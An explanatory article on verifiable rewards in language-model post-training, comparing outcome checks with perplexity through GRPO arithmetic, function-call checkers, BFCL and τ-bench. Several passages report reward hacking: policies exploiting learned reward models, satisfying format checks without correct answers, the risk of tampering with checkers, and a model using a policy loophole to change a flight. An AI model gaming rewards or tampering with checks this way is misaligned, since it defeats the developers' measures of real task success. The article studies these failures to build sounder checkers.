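# Verifiable rewards in post-training and the case for outcome measures over perplexity

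## Post-training, perplexity and rewards that a program can check

A verifiable reward is a score that a program gives to a language model's output during training by checking the result against a criterion fixed in advance. For example, a model that has to book a meeting room issues a function call, which is a structured request to run a named piece of software with given arguments. A program runs the call, checks the calendar, and returns 1 if the right booking is there and 0 if it isn't. Developers use such scores in post-training, which covers all training after a model's first and longest round on text. Perplexity, a much older measure, shows how well a model predicts a given text, but not whether the text accomplishes anything. The two measures can rank the same pair of models differently, and a developer then has to decide which one to follow.

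### What each stage of training optimises

In pre-training, developers run a very large body of text through the model and adjust its weights so that, at each point, it gives a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. This produces a fluent model that stores a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably do what a user asks. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Post-training*, warn that there are limits to what one can expect from a model trained only to predict the next word.

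Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps that objective and changes the text. Developers collect prompts together with example responses and train the model to reproduce each response token by token. For a prompt *x* and an example response *y* of *N* tokens, SFT minimises the loss

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

which is the average negative log-probability of the example's tokens. The example is the whole standard here. Nothing in the loss records whether a response did its job.

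Reinforcement learning drops the example. The model, which the literature calls the policy in this role, writes its own responses, each response gets a score, and training shifts probability towards the responses that scored well. *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026) gives the objective for verifiable rewards as

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

Training adjusts the weights θ to maximize the average reward *r* over prompts from the training set *D* and responses sampled from the policy π. The wording of a response matters only if it affects *r*. In *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, Lambert describes ordinary fine-tuning as matching completions and this kind of reinforcement learning as matching answers. He also notes that fine-tuning usually makes one or two passes over its data, while reinforcement learning can make hundreds or thousands of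 passes over the same few problems.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning are mathematically similar. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes both with a single formula, in which each update sums the gradients of the tokens' log-probabilities, each multiplied by a coefficient. In SFT, the text comes from a curated set and the coefficient is 1 for every token. In reinforcement learning, the text comes from the model being trained, and the coefficient depends on the reward and can be negative. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a text it trains on less likely, while SFT can only make it more likely.

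### Perplexity

The perplexity of a text under a model is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the text's tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\ldots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

Suppose each word in "Please close the door" is one token, and a model gives the four words probabilities of 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, each based on the words before it. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −2.08, −1.39, −0.69 and −1.39, which average −1.386. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative of that average, which here is 4. Singh (2020), in *Natural Language Processing*, defines perplexity equivalently as the *N*th root of the inverse probability of the text, where *N* is the number of tokens. This is quicker to calculate by hand. The four probabilities multiply to 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4. A perplexity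 of 4 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were picking among four equally likely tokens at each step. Lower is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1.

Perplexity computed on the example responses is *e* raised to the power of the SFT loss. Because SFT trains the model to reduce that loss, it also lowers perplexity on those examples, and this drop is not independent evidence that the model has got better at the task.

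Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, say the best way to evaluate a language model is to put it into an application and measure how much the application improves. They call this end-to-end test the only way to know whether an improvement will help the task at hand. But it requires running the whole speech recogniser or translation system again for every comparison. The field settled on perplexity because it avoids those runs, and Jurafsky and Martin describe it as the standard application-independent measure for both large neural models and the simple word-counting models their chapter is about.

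Perplexity suits pre-training particularly well because a model at that stage has no single task to succeed at. Nobody has to label the data, since the correct answer is the next word of the text. The model computes the probabilities in one pass over a held-out text, without generating anything. Every token contributes to perplexity, so small improvements are visible, while a success rate over 100 tasks moves in whole percentage points and, near 50%, has a standard error of about 5 points. The main precaution is to keep the test text out of the training data, since a model that has already seen the text will give it an artificially high probability.

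Most of these conveniences remain in post-training, but the model now has a task, and the remark about end-to-end testing begins to apply.

### One training step with a checker

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces *r* with a program. Papers often call this program a verifier, though "checker" is plainer. An easy case is enough here, because what a task needs before anyone can write a checker for it is a separate subject.

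The prompt, which comes from Lambert, asks for the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. Suppose the policy samples four complete responses, known as rollouts. Each contains working and a final number, typeset in a box so that a short pattern-matching program can find it. The checker extracts the number and compares it with the reference answer, 77. One rollout ends in 77 and earns a reward of 1, while the other three end in something else and earn 0. The working does not affect the reward.

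A reward of 1 means little by itself. If the policy nearly always gets this sum right, one more correct answer is hardly worth reinforcing, and if it nearly always fails, a correct answer is worth a lot. The algorithm needs a baseline. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the usual choice for language models, gets one from a value model, a further network of roughly the policy's own size that learns to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* removed that network and used the average reward of the rollouts for the same prompt. This is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. Each rollout gets an advantage:

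$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

where *G* is the number of rollouts in the group. For rewards 1, 0, 0, 0 the mean is 0.25. The squared deviations are 0.5625 once and 0.0625 three times, which average to 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct rollout gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. (Software that divides by *G* − 1 in the standard deviation gives +1.5 and −0.5 instead, which changes the size of the step and not its direction.)

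The update then gives every token of the correct rollout a weight of +1.73 and every token of the wrong ones a weight of −0.58, which makes the correct rollout more probable and the wrong ones less probable. Sound steps inside a wrong rollout also get the negative weight. A clipping rule limits how much one batch can change any probability. Many recipes also add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from a reference copy of itself. The updated policy then generates new rollouts, and the cycle repeats.

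When a share *p* of the group is correct, the formula reduces to √((1 − *p*)/*p*) for a correct rollout and −√(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for a wrong one. In a group of sixteen, a single success gets about +3.87, while each of fifteen successes gets about +0.26. Rare successes therefore count for much more, which suits a method meant to turn an occasional behaviour into a regular one. Dividing by the standard deviation is still a design choice. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves it out, and the four rollouts above would then get +0.75 and −0.25.

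If all four rollouts are right, or all four wrong, every reward equals the mean and every numerator is zero. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero, so every advantage is 0. The group takes as much computing time as any other but contains no information about which responses to prefer. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, note that such groups are common even when the checker makes no mistakes. For example, a policy that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all sixteen attempts in about 85% of groups. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) follows DAPO, a variant of GRPO that keeps a group only if it holds at least one correct and one incorrect response. In practice, RLVR therefore needs problems the policy can already solve some of the time.

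### Rewards learned from preferences

The reward in this kind of training used to come mostly from another model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to predict which response people prefer. They then train the policy using the reward model's score as the reward. It is hard to see an alternative for a request such as explaining opportunity cost (Lambert's example), because a good explanation is clear, accurate and complete, and there is no stored answer to compare it with.

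The drawback is that the reward is now an estimate, and a policy under enough training pressure can find responses that the reward model scores highly but no person would. This is called reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025) gave reward hacking as its reason for not using learned reward models for mathematics, code and logic. The company did use them for general requests, with 66,000 preference pairs for helpfulness judged by an earlier DeepSeek model instead of people. However, it used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer exposure could lead to hacking.

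A small experiment in *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) also offers some support for this. It added a reward model's score to the checked reward. The checked reward alone gave better results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the combination gave noisier averages elsewhere. The experiment used one reward model and one training set, so it justifies little more than caution about combining the two. A checked reward also depends on human judgement, because people write the reference answer and the checking program, and either can be wrong.

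### Where the name and the method come from

*Tülu 3* also introduced the term RLVR. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit laboratory, released it in November 2024 as an openly documented post-training recipe that began with SFT, continued with preference tuning, and ended with a stage that used checked rewards. Lambert recalls that the team had meant to call that last stage reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. The name didn't quite fit, because for code or precise instructions a program can confirm a response even when many different responses would be correct. The stage used roughly 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions with checkable constraints, and gave a reward of 10 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. It used PPO. GRPO had appeared nine months earlier with a learned reward model. The algorithm and the type of reward are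 separate choices, though people now tend to mention them together.

The gains in *Tülu 3* were fairly narrow. In the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, the last stage of training raised the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 59.9 to 67.3. The average over all benchmarks rose only from 79.6 to 80.7, and both coding scores fell by about a point. Lambert and colleagues presented the method as a simplified form of earlier work, and researchers had been training models on the correctness of their answers since at least 2022.

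DeepSeek-R1 made the method common in January 2025. For a version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped SFT and applied GRPO directly to a pre-trained model, with one reward for the correct answer and another for the correct format. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. OpenAI's o1 had come out a few months earlier, but DeepSeek published its procedure and its weights. By 2026, most open reasoning models were trained with RLVR, according to Gupta and Joshi.

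### Measuring a model and training it

A claim has developed alongside this practice that, after pre-training, how often a model accomplishes the task is a better guide than how well it predicts a reference text. "Guide" covers two different uses.

Developers can use outcomes to measure a model or to train it. To measure a model, they count how many held-out tasks it accomplishes, for example out of 500. They use this number to compare models, choose among saved checkpoints and decide when to stop training, and it applies equally well to a model that has only had SFT. To train a model, they use the outcome as a signal in the update that changes its weights. Lambert and colleagues did both in the same runs. They used the checker to reward rollouts on the training prompts, then picked the checkpoint that did best on a separate set of development benchmarks.

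A measure used to compare models has to rank them correctly. A training signal has to vary among the rollouts for one prompt, and it has to stay tied to the task while training pushes the policy to raise it. Ten thousand tasks are enough to measure a 1% success rate easily, but a model with that rate is hard to train because most of its groups of rollouts will be all zeros. A checker with a loophole may rank a set of SFT models well, because nothing in their training led them to the loophole, and still fail badly as a reward. So evidence that a score works for one use doesn't show that it works for the other. Even if perplexity turned out to rank fine-tuned models badly, a reward built from the model's own probabilities might still train them well. Likewise, a successful RLVR run does not by itself establish that success rates are the better way to compare two models.

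## What makes a reward verifiable, shown on a function call

Checking whether a sum comes to 77 takes one comparison. A request such as "Move my Friday 3 pm call with Ana to Monday at 10" has more parts, and a program can check it in several ways that don't always agree. Suppose that today is Wednesday 7 October 2026. The calendar holds a half-hour event on Friday 9 October at 15:00 with the title "Call with Ana", the identifier `evt_412`, an invitation to Ana and a video link. The model has already looked the event up and can call three functions: `update_event`, `create_event` and `delete_event`. A person wrote this reference call beforehand:

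`update_event(event_id="evt_412", start="2026-10-12T10:00")`

### Conditions for a verifiable reward

The developer has to fix the criterion before the model responds. Here that means writing down that the call belongs on Monday 12 October at 10:00, instead of deciding afterwards whether the result is close enough. LiveMCPBench, a test of tool use, only partly meets this condition, because a language model writes new grading points for each task every time the test runs. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* that scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8% across 23 runs with the same model, though some of that spread came from the model behaving differently between runs.

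The checker also has to score every response, including unusable ones. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese version of the widely used customer-service agent test τ-bench, reports that the original scoring program did not do this. The program treated empty replies and malformed function calls as technical faults, retried them up to three times, and then left them out of the score. On the airline tasks, a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 93.3% under that rule and 28.7% when such trials were counted as failures. In training, the same rule would drop broken calls from the group of rollouts, so training would not discourage the policy from producing them.

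A verifiable reward has to come from something other than the policy's own confidence. If a model assigns high probability to Monday being the 13th, that probability should not increase the reward. Some training methods reward confidence, or agreement among a model's own samples. These methods may still be useful, but their rewards don't depend on what happened to the calendar.

Every practical checker makes some false acceptances, which reward wrong responses, and some false rejections, which make right responses less likely next time. How many of these errors a developer can tolerate depends on the use.

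Checks also vary in how long they take. Training DeepSeek's R1-Zero required checking each of roughly 5.3 million rollouts. At one second per check, a single processor would need two months, and developers can split the work across many processors. The experts who reviewed runs for Vaghasiya and colleagues took about 10.8 minutes per task. At that rate, reviewing all of R1-Zero's rollouts would take nearly a million hours.

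Finally, the policy must have no way to alter the check. The program that inspects the calendar should read it through its own connection and keep the reference call where none of the three functions can reach it. Rollouts must also be isolated from each other, since sixteen attempts at moving one event in a shared calendar would spoil each other's results. Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, give every rollout its own session on the server and reset the data to a known starting state. Developers can only block the ways of tampering they think of, and a model with a command line has many more ways to tamper than a model with three calendar functions.

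To be fully verifiable, a reward must meet three yes-or-no conditions: it applies a fixed criterion, returns a verdict every time, and does not depend on the policy's confidence. A reward with a high error rate or a resource-intensive check is still verifiable but less useful.

### Six checks on five outputs

A program can look at the model's output at six levels:

1. It parses the text. Function calls usually come in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data, and a missing bracket makes the call unreadable.
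2. It looks the function's name up in the list of available functions.
3. It compares the arguments with the function's schema, which lists the parameters and the type of each.
4. It compares the whole call with the reference call.
5. It runs the call and watches for an error.
6. It inspects the calendar afterwards.

Five possible outputs fare as follows. A dash marks a check that has nothing to work on.

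| Output | Parses | Real function | Fits schema | Matches reference | Runs | Right final state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `update_event` with a bracket missing | fail | – | – | – | – | fail |
| `reschedule_call`, which does not exist | pass | fail | – | fail | fail | fail |
| `update_event` to Tuesday 13 October, 10:00 | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| `update_event` to Monday 12 October, 10:00 | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
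| `delete_event`, then `create_event` for Monday, 10:00 | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass | depends on the fields compared |

A function call can run without error and still fail the task. The Tuesday function call is well formed, and the server accepts it and returns a confirmation, but Ana's call ends up on the wrong day. The calendar software can't detect the mistake because it has no record of what the user asked for. It also can't detect when a real function is the wrong one to use. For example, a lone `create_event` for Monday would run without error but leave the user with two scheduled calls.

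Errors of this sort are common. *ToolRM* (Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,500 incorrect calls from 25 models. Only 15 had a bad output format. Another 109 lacked a required parameter, had one of the wrong type or included one that the schema doesn't list, so parsing and schema checks together would catch about 8% of the set. In 650 cases the only fault was a wrong value, such as 5 players where the user wanted 6. The set includes one wrong call per request, chosen at random from the models' errors, so the proportions are only a rough guide to the mix of errors a single model would make.

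Training schemes that give partial credit for the lower levels have to allow for this. Abdelaziz and colleagues use a validity score that gives a third each for a real function name, fitting parameters and a clean run, so the Tuesday call would get full marks on it. They add other terms to the reward, including a small one for argument values. *TIER* (Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues, 2026) rewards format, schema, execution and the final answer separately. It reports that when the answer had too little weight, models satisfied the other checks without getting the answer right.

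If the model deletes the event and creates a new one, the user may end up with exactly what they wanted. A checker that compares calls with the reference still rejects this, because the reference contains a single `update_event`. The number of acceptable call sequences grows with the number of steps, which is why Kulkarni and colleagues avoid reference calls and judge a sequence by whether it runs and what it produces.

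Checking the calendar avoids the problem of different routes to the same result, but someone still has to decide which fields count. A program that compares only title, start time and guests will accept the new event, while one that compares complete records will reject it because the calendar has given the event a new identifier. Neither choice is obviously right. The user doesn't care about the identifier, but the video link is gone unless the model copied it, and Ana may have received a cancellation followed by a new invitation. *Forethought* (2026) describes a review of failed test runs in which the reviewers accepted a different path to the same scored state but still counted an unrequested action with real side effects as an error. Under that rule, the lost link and the cancellation notice would probably count against the model.

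Vaghasiya and colleagues propose naming the relevant facts one by one, as state predicates. Each predicate *g* is a small test on the final state *s*, and the output passes only if all *m* of them hold:

$$C_{\text{state}} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[\,g_j(s) = 1\,]$$

For this request, the predicates could be that exactly one call with Ana starts on Monday at 10:00, that no call with her remains on Friday, that the new call lasts thirty minutes and has the video link, and that every other event is unchanged. The last predicate is easy to forget, but without it a model could delete everything else on Monday to make room and still pass. Vaghasiya and colleagues tested their own benchmark, which adds a language-model judge for matters such as tone. The benchmark's verdict agreed with experts in 401 of 420 runs, and all 19 disagreements were false rejections. Because they also built the tasks,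 the result supports the design but doesn't show how well it would work on other people's tasks.

### The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) has used most of these levels at some point. According to the project's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* page, the first version compared calls with references, and later versions added functions contributed by companies and open-source users, then multi-turn conversations, then web search and memory.

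The comparison works on abstract syntax trees. A parser turns the call into a tree with the function's name at the root and the arguments as branches, so spacing and the order of named arguments no longer matter. The checker then looks through the tree for the right function name, the required parameters and suitable types, as *APIGen* (2024) describes, and compares each value with a list of accepted ones. The check doesn't require running the function. The leaderboard's paper, *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, stresses that the method scales easily to thousands of functions, many of which would be private services that outsiders can't call.

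Early versions also ran some calls. For these, as *Granite Code Models* (2024) explains, the checker compares the output of the model's call with that of the reference call. This accepts more ways of writing the call, but it catches only errors that change the output. If `update_event` returned only "success", the Tuesday and Monday calls would look identical.

Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026) found faults in the tree comparison when they applied BFCL's checker to four other datasets and studied the calls it rejected. They did this for *Switchcraft*, a system that picks the cheapest suitable model for each request. The checker compares lists in order, so a book search for "haunted house" and "mystery" fails if the reference has the keywords the other way round. It treats every parameter in the reference as required, so a call that leaves out `page=0` fails even where the documentation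 gives 0 as the default. It rejects "15 June" if the reference has "15th June". Any parameter with the standard type "object" crashes the comparison, and the checker then marks the response wrong even if it is identical to the reference. The checker did reasonably well on BFCL's own single-turn tasks, but on one of the other datasets it marked every response wrong, while a repaired version accepted 53%.

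The repairs also take judgement. BFCL's checker rejected a birth date of "1990-05-15T00:00:00" because the reference ended in "Z", which marks the time as universal time (UTC). Ignoring the "Z" is harmless for a birth date. But if the user with the 10 o'clock call lives in Madrid, where clocks are two hours ahead of UTC in mid-October, adding the "Z" would move the call to noon. A rule that removes false rejections from one dataset can therefore produce false acceptances in another, so the developer has to know what the field is for.

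In its multi-turn tasks, BFCL simulates the software, runs all the calls the model makes in a turn and compares the resulting state with the one the reference calls produce. The model's results must also include every result the reference calls returned. A model that makes a mistake and repairs it within the turn can therefore still get credit. Such repairs are common. In the runs for *Switchcraft*, between 12% and 45% of each model's correct turns contained at least one failed call. But the second requirement makes the score depend partly on which calls the model makes. If the reference looks the event up before moving it, a model that already has the identifier and skips the lookup can fail even though it leaves the calendar in the correct state.

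Vaghasiya and colleagues examined the state comparison in BFCL's fourth version. They found that it rejected responses over differences in punctuation, and because it compared whole records when only some fields mattered to the request. The same error label also covered real failures, such as models leaving out a required action, so a developer can't discard every state mismatch as noise.

Some developers use the tree comparison as the training reward. In *Reasoning through Exploration*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2025) give a reward of 1 for a call that matches the reference and has the required format, and 0 for anything else. If the reference contains no function call, any response that follows the format and isn't a call gets a 1, so a helpful question to the user and a line of nonsense would get the same reward.

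### τ-bench

τ-bench puts nearly all its weight on the final state. Each task, as Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) set it out in *τ-bench*, has an instruction for a simulated customer, whom a language model plays, and a list of the database changes that a correct agent would make. The agent talks to the customer, looks things up and changes records. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the goal state and searches the agent's messages for required pieces of text. The reward is the product of the two results,

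$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}} \in \{0, 1\}$$

so failing either gives 0. In one retail task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle, exchange a pet bed and a chair, and know what each option would save her. The agent passes if the only change to the database is the return of the bottle and its messages contain "54.04" and "41.64". It can read whatever records it likes and phrase its replies as it pleases.

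Comparing the entire database avoids having to decide which fields count and keeps the checking program simple, but it works only if each task has a single right outcome. The effort therefore goes into writing the tasks. Yao and colleagues wrote the customers' instructions to allow only that outcome, ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo, and examined the tasks it rarely or never solved.

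Some tasks were still ambiguous. Yano and colleagues found tasks in which the customer has several payment cards and the instruction doesn't say which to use, so the agent has to guess and passes only if it picks the one in the reference. They judged about 10% of the airline and retail tasks invalid, even after earlier revisions of the benchmark. The *Benchmark* page of Princeton HAL, a university leaderboard for agents, reports known issues in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. The faults HAL removed for its cleaned version include answers that break the airline's policy and requests for dates that had already passed.

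The opposite error arises when the right outcome is no change. If a customer asks for a refund that the policy forbids, the correct agent refuses and the database stays the same, but it also stays the same if the agent does nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks (2025)* reports that an agent that returned immediately scored 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail ones. An agent that printed all the data it had did slightly better, because its output also contained some of the required text. Vaghasiya and colleagues found a related case in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. A customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the conversation to a human without returning either. The checker passed the agent because the expected outcome was an unchanged database.

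The text search has its own weaknesses. In another τ²-bench task that Vaghasiya and colleagues describe, a customer cancels two flight reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. The remaining two cost $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answered $708. It also took all five expected actions and left the database in the correct state. It failed because the checker searched for "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights.

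Yao and colleagues noted a limit that no improvement in the database comparison would fix. The retail policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before it changes an order. An agent that skips this step leaves the same database as one that asks, so both pass. To catch the difference, the checker would also have to read the conversation.

### One-sided checks

A parse check can prove that an output is wrong, for instance when a bracket is missing, but passing it proves almost nothing. The same is true of the name and schema checks, and of the execution check when the model gets only one call. If the model can make several calls and correct its mistakes, an error message no longer proves failure. By contrast, matching a reference can show that a response is right, provided the reference is right, but a mismatch does not prove the response wrong.

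Passing a set of tests is weak evidence in programming too. A test runs the model's program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. One failed test exposes a bug, but a program can pass every test in the set and fail on the next input. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measure the imbalance with two probabilities. Writing *r* for the checker's verdict and *r*\* for the truth, they define

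$$q_{\text{neg}} = \Pr(r^* = 0 \mid r = 0), \qquad q_{\text{pos}} = \Pr(r^* = 0 \mid r = 1)$$

*q*<sub>neg</sub> is the share of rejected responses that are wrong, and *q*<sub>pos</sub> is the share of accepted responses that are wrong. A one-sided check has a high *q*<sub>neg</sub> and a *q*<sub>pos</sub> well above zero. For Qwen3-4B on the public tests of TACO, a set of programming problems, *q*<sub>neg</sub> was 100% and *q*<sub>pos</sub> was 64.5%. On CodeContests, another such set, *q*<sub>pos</sub> was only 20.7%.

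The tests were about equally good in the two cases, catching 88% of the wrong programs on TACO and 91% on CodeContests, but the model was right less often on TACO. Bayes' rule gives an accuracy of about 6% on TACO and 25% on CodeContests. Out of 1,000 attempts on TACO, roughly 62 are correct and pass, and 938 are wrong, of which about 113 also pass, so most passing programs are wrong. A pass from the same checker is therefore weaker evidence of correctness when the policy is weak or the problems are hard, and a developer who measured *q*<sub>pos</sub> on an easy set would be too optimistic about a hard one.

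Unit tests of this sort never reject a correct program as long as the expected outputs are right, but a language model looking for mistakes might. When Xu and colleagues had Qwen3-4B check solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, 95.8% of its rejections were justified, but it caught only 12.5% of the wrong solutions. They conclude that training should lower the probability of rejected responses and treat accepted ones as unlabelled, whereas GRPO in its usual form rewards accepted responses as if they were right.

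### The specification and the intention

Even a checker that makes no mistakes only compares a response with what somebody wrote down, which can be wrong. *A Matter of TASTE (2026)*, a paper on building tests for agents, therefore requires a valid task to be correct as well as automatically checkable by a program.

Mathematical proof shows the gap most clearly, because the checking there is as reliable as checking gets. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and a small program at its core verifies every step. Suppose a developer wants a model to prove that there are infinitely many twin primes, that is, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. This is a famously hard conjecture. One way to put it is that for every number *N* there is a prime *p* larger than *N* for which *p* + 2 is also prime:

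$$\forall N\; \exists p\; \big(p > N \;\wedge\; \mathrm{Prime}(p) \;\wedge\; \mathrm{Prime}(p+2)\big)$$

Now suppose that the developer writes "if *p* is larger than *N*, then" where the statement needs "*p* is larger than *N*, and":

$$\forall N\; \exists p\; \big(p > N \;\rightarrow\; \mathrm{Prime}(p) \wedge \mathrm{Prime}(p+2)\big)$$

The two lines look much alike, but the second is trivial. We can choose *p* equal to *N*. Then *p* is not larger than *N*, so the "if" part is false, and an implication with a false "if" part is true. Lean will correctly accept a one-line proof, since the proof establishes the statement as written. The reward is 1, even though the proof shows nothing about primes. Extra care in Lean's core would not help, because the mistake is in the statement, which was written before the model started its proof.

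Dates cause a more ordinary form of the same problem. ConFETTI, a set of 506 function-calling conversations, contains requests to fly "on the 25th of December" whose reference calls have the year 2023, though nothing in the conversation gives a year. For *Switchcraft*, Agarwal and colleagues added missing information, nearly always a year or a month, to 86 of the conversations and separately corrected 71 reference calls. Ana's call is open to similar doubts. On a Wednesday, most people would take "Monday" to mean the 12th and "at 10" to mean the morning, and the reference call assumes both. A model that asked "10 in the morning?" before acting would fail every check of the call or the calendar in the table.

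A specification can also be looser than the intention behind it. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Claude Opus 4.5* quotes a case from Anthropic's model card for that model, involving an airline task in τ²-bench. The airline's policy barred changes to basic economy flights but let passengers change cabin class, and let those in other cabins change their flights. The model upgraded the customer and then changed the flight. The reference answer was a refusal, so the model failed the task, although the policy's wording allowed each step. Anthropic found that the behaviour disappeared once the policy stated that its purpose was to prevent any route to a change.

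## Theory: why low perplexity does not guarantee a correct result

Suppose that the reference call for moving Ana's meeting is 40 tokens long and that one token, "12", gives the day. Model A gives a probability of 0.99 to every correct token except the "12", which gets 0.05. The other 0.95 goes to "13". Model B gives 0.90 to every correct token. Their perplexities on the reference call are

$$\mathrm{PPL}_A = \exp\left(-\frac{39\ln 0.99 + \ln 0.05}{40}\right) \approx 1.09, \qquad \mathrm{PPL}_B = \frac{1}{0.90} \approx 1.11$$

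so A has the lower perplexity. Now let both models write the call by greedy decoding, which means taking the likeliest token at each step. A writes "13" and moves the meeting to Tuesday. B gets all 40 tokens right.

This outcome depends on the decoding. Under plain sampling, the software draws each token at random with the probability the model gives it, so the chance of producing the reference call is the product of the 40 probabilities. That product equals the perplexity raised to the power −40, which is about 3.4% for A and 1.5% for B. Both models usually fail, but A makes the right call more than twice as often, so perplexity ranks them correctly. If a prompt has only one acceptable response and the software samples plainly, the success rate can be calculated from the perplexity on that response and its length in tokens.

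However, A loses its lead at lower sampling temperatures. Developers often use a temperature θ below 1, which means raising each probability to the power 1/θ and rescaling, so that likely tokens become even likelier. If all the leftover probability at each step belongs to a single alternative, B leads by 3.5% to 2.9% at a temperature of 0.9 and by 61% to 0.3% at 0.5.

### When the two measures part

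Greedy decoding picks the correct token whenever that token is the most probable, however small the margin. A model that gives 0.51 to every correct token has a perplexity of 1.96 and still writes the whole call correctly. A low enough perplexity does guarantee a correct greedy result, but the threshold is very strict. If the whole reference has a probability above 1/2, then so does each of its tokens, and greedy decoding must reproduce it. For a reference of *N* tokens, this happens when the perplexity is below 2<sup>1/*N*</sup>, which is 1.0175 for 40 tokens and 1.0002 for 4,000. Above that threshold, greedy decoding can still get a token wrong.

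A second cause is that many tasks have several right answers. Suppose one model assigns probability 0.45 to the reference call and 0.45 to an equally good call that writes the time as 10:00:00. Another assigns 0.60 to the reference and 0.40 to an incorrect call for Tuesday. The second model has lower perplexity on the reference, but under plain sampling it succeeds 60% of the time, while the first succeeds 90% of the time. The probability of the reference is only a lower bound on the chance of success. For a mathematics problem with a page of working, where countless wordings lead to the same answer, the bound is too loose to be of much use.

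Even with one right answer per prompt, perplexity and success rate are only sure to agree on a single prompt. Over a test set, perplexity depends on the average of the log probabilities, so one very low probability can outweigh a high one elsewhere. A model that produces the right call with probability 0.9 on one prompt and 0.001 on another succeeds 45% of the time on average. A model with probability 0.1 on both succeeds only 10% of the time, but has lower perplexity if the calls are equally long.

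Length makes matters worse. A perplexity of 1.02 means a 45% chance of sampling a 40-token reference exactly, and practically no chance for one of 4,000 tokens. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, work out the consequences for best-of-*N* sampling, in which a model writes *N* responses and a checker picks the best. They start from the KL divergence between the training data and the model, which is the part of the loss on whole responses that a better model could remove. If good responses are reasonably common in the data, then a model comes within ε of full success with about

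$$N \approx \exp\left(\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

samples. But the divergence generally grows with the length of the response, even if the loss per token stays modest, so the formula calls for exponentially more samples as responses get longer. Chen and colleagues prove that a bound on the loss per token can't guarantee anything better.

Chen and colleagues propose coverage as an alternative measure. It measures how often a response drawn from the data is at least *N* times less likely under the model than in the data, because *N* samples from the model will probably miss such a response. In a small graph-reasoning experiment, the divergence kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse, and coverage predicted best-of-*N* success better than the divergence did when *N* was large. They also prove that training on likelihood can improve coverage faster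 than it improves the loss, without the same penalty for length. Such training may therefore produce a good starting point for reinforcement learning, even though the loss is a poor measure of whether it has.

Perplexity scores each token as a continuation of the reference text, while a model in use continues from its own output. This difference doesn't affect the result when the output must match the reference exactly, because the first wrong token already makes it incorrect. It does matter when the model can recover from a deviation or make it worse. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri et al., 2022) applies a bound from imitation learning to this case. If a model's average error per step on reference text is ε, its total excess error over *T* steps of its own text lies between *T*ε and *T*²ε. Perplexity captures ε but not where in that range the model falls.

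Arora and colleagues measured this with a small GPT-2 model on 20,000 prompts from Wikipedia. Its errors exceeded the lower bound by 61% under greedy decoding and by 39% under plain sampling. They used another GPT-2 model as the source of truth, and both models are weak by today's standards, so the percentages don't apply to current models. A model can also depart from the reference text harmlessly, as when an agent repairs a failed call.

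### A proof for long inputs

Averaging can almost completely hide a mistake in a long enough text. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero et al., 2026) proves this for a copying task, in which a model receives a string of 0s and 1s followed by a stop mark and has to repeat the string.

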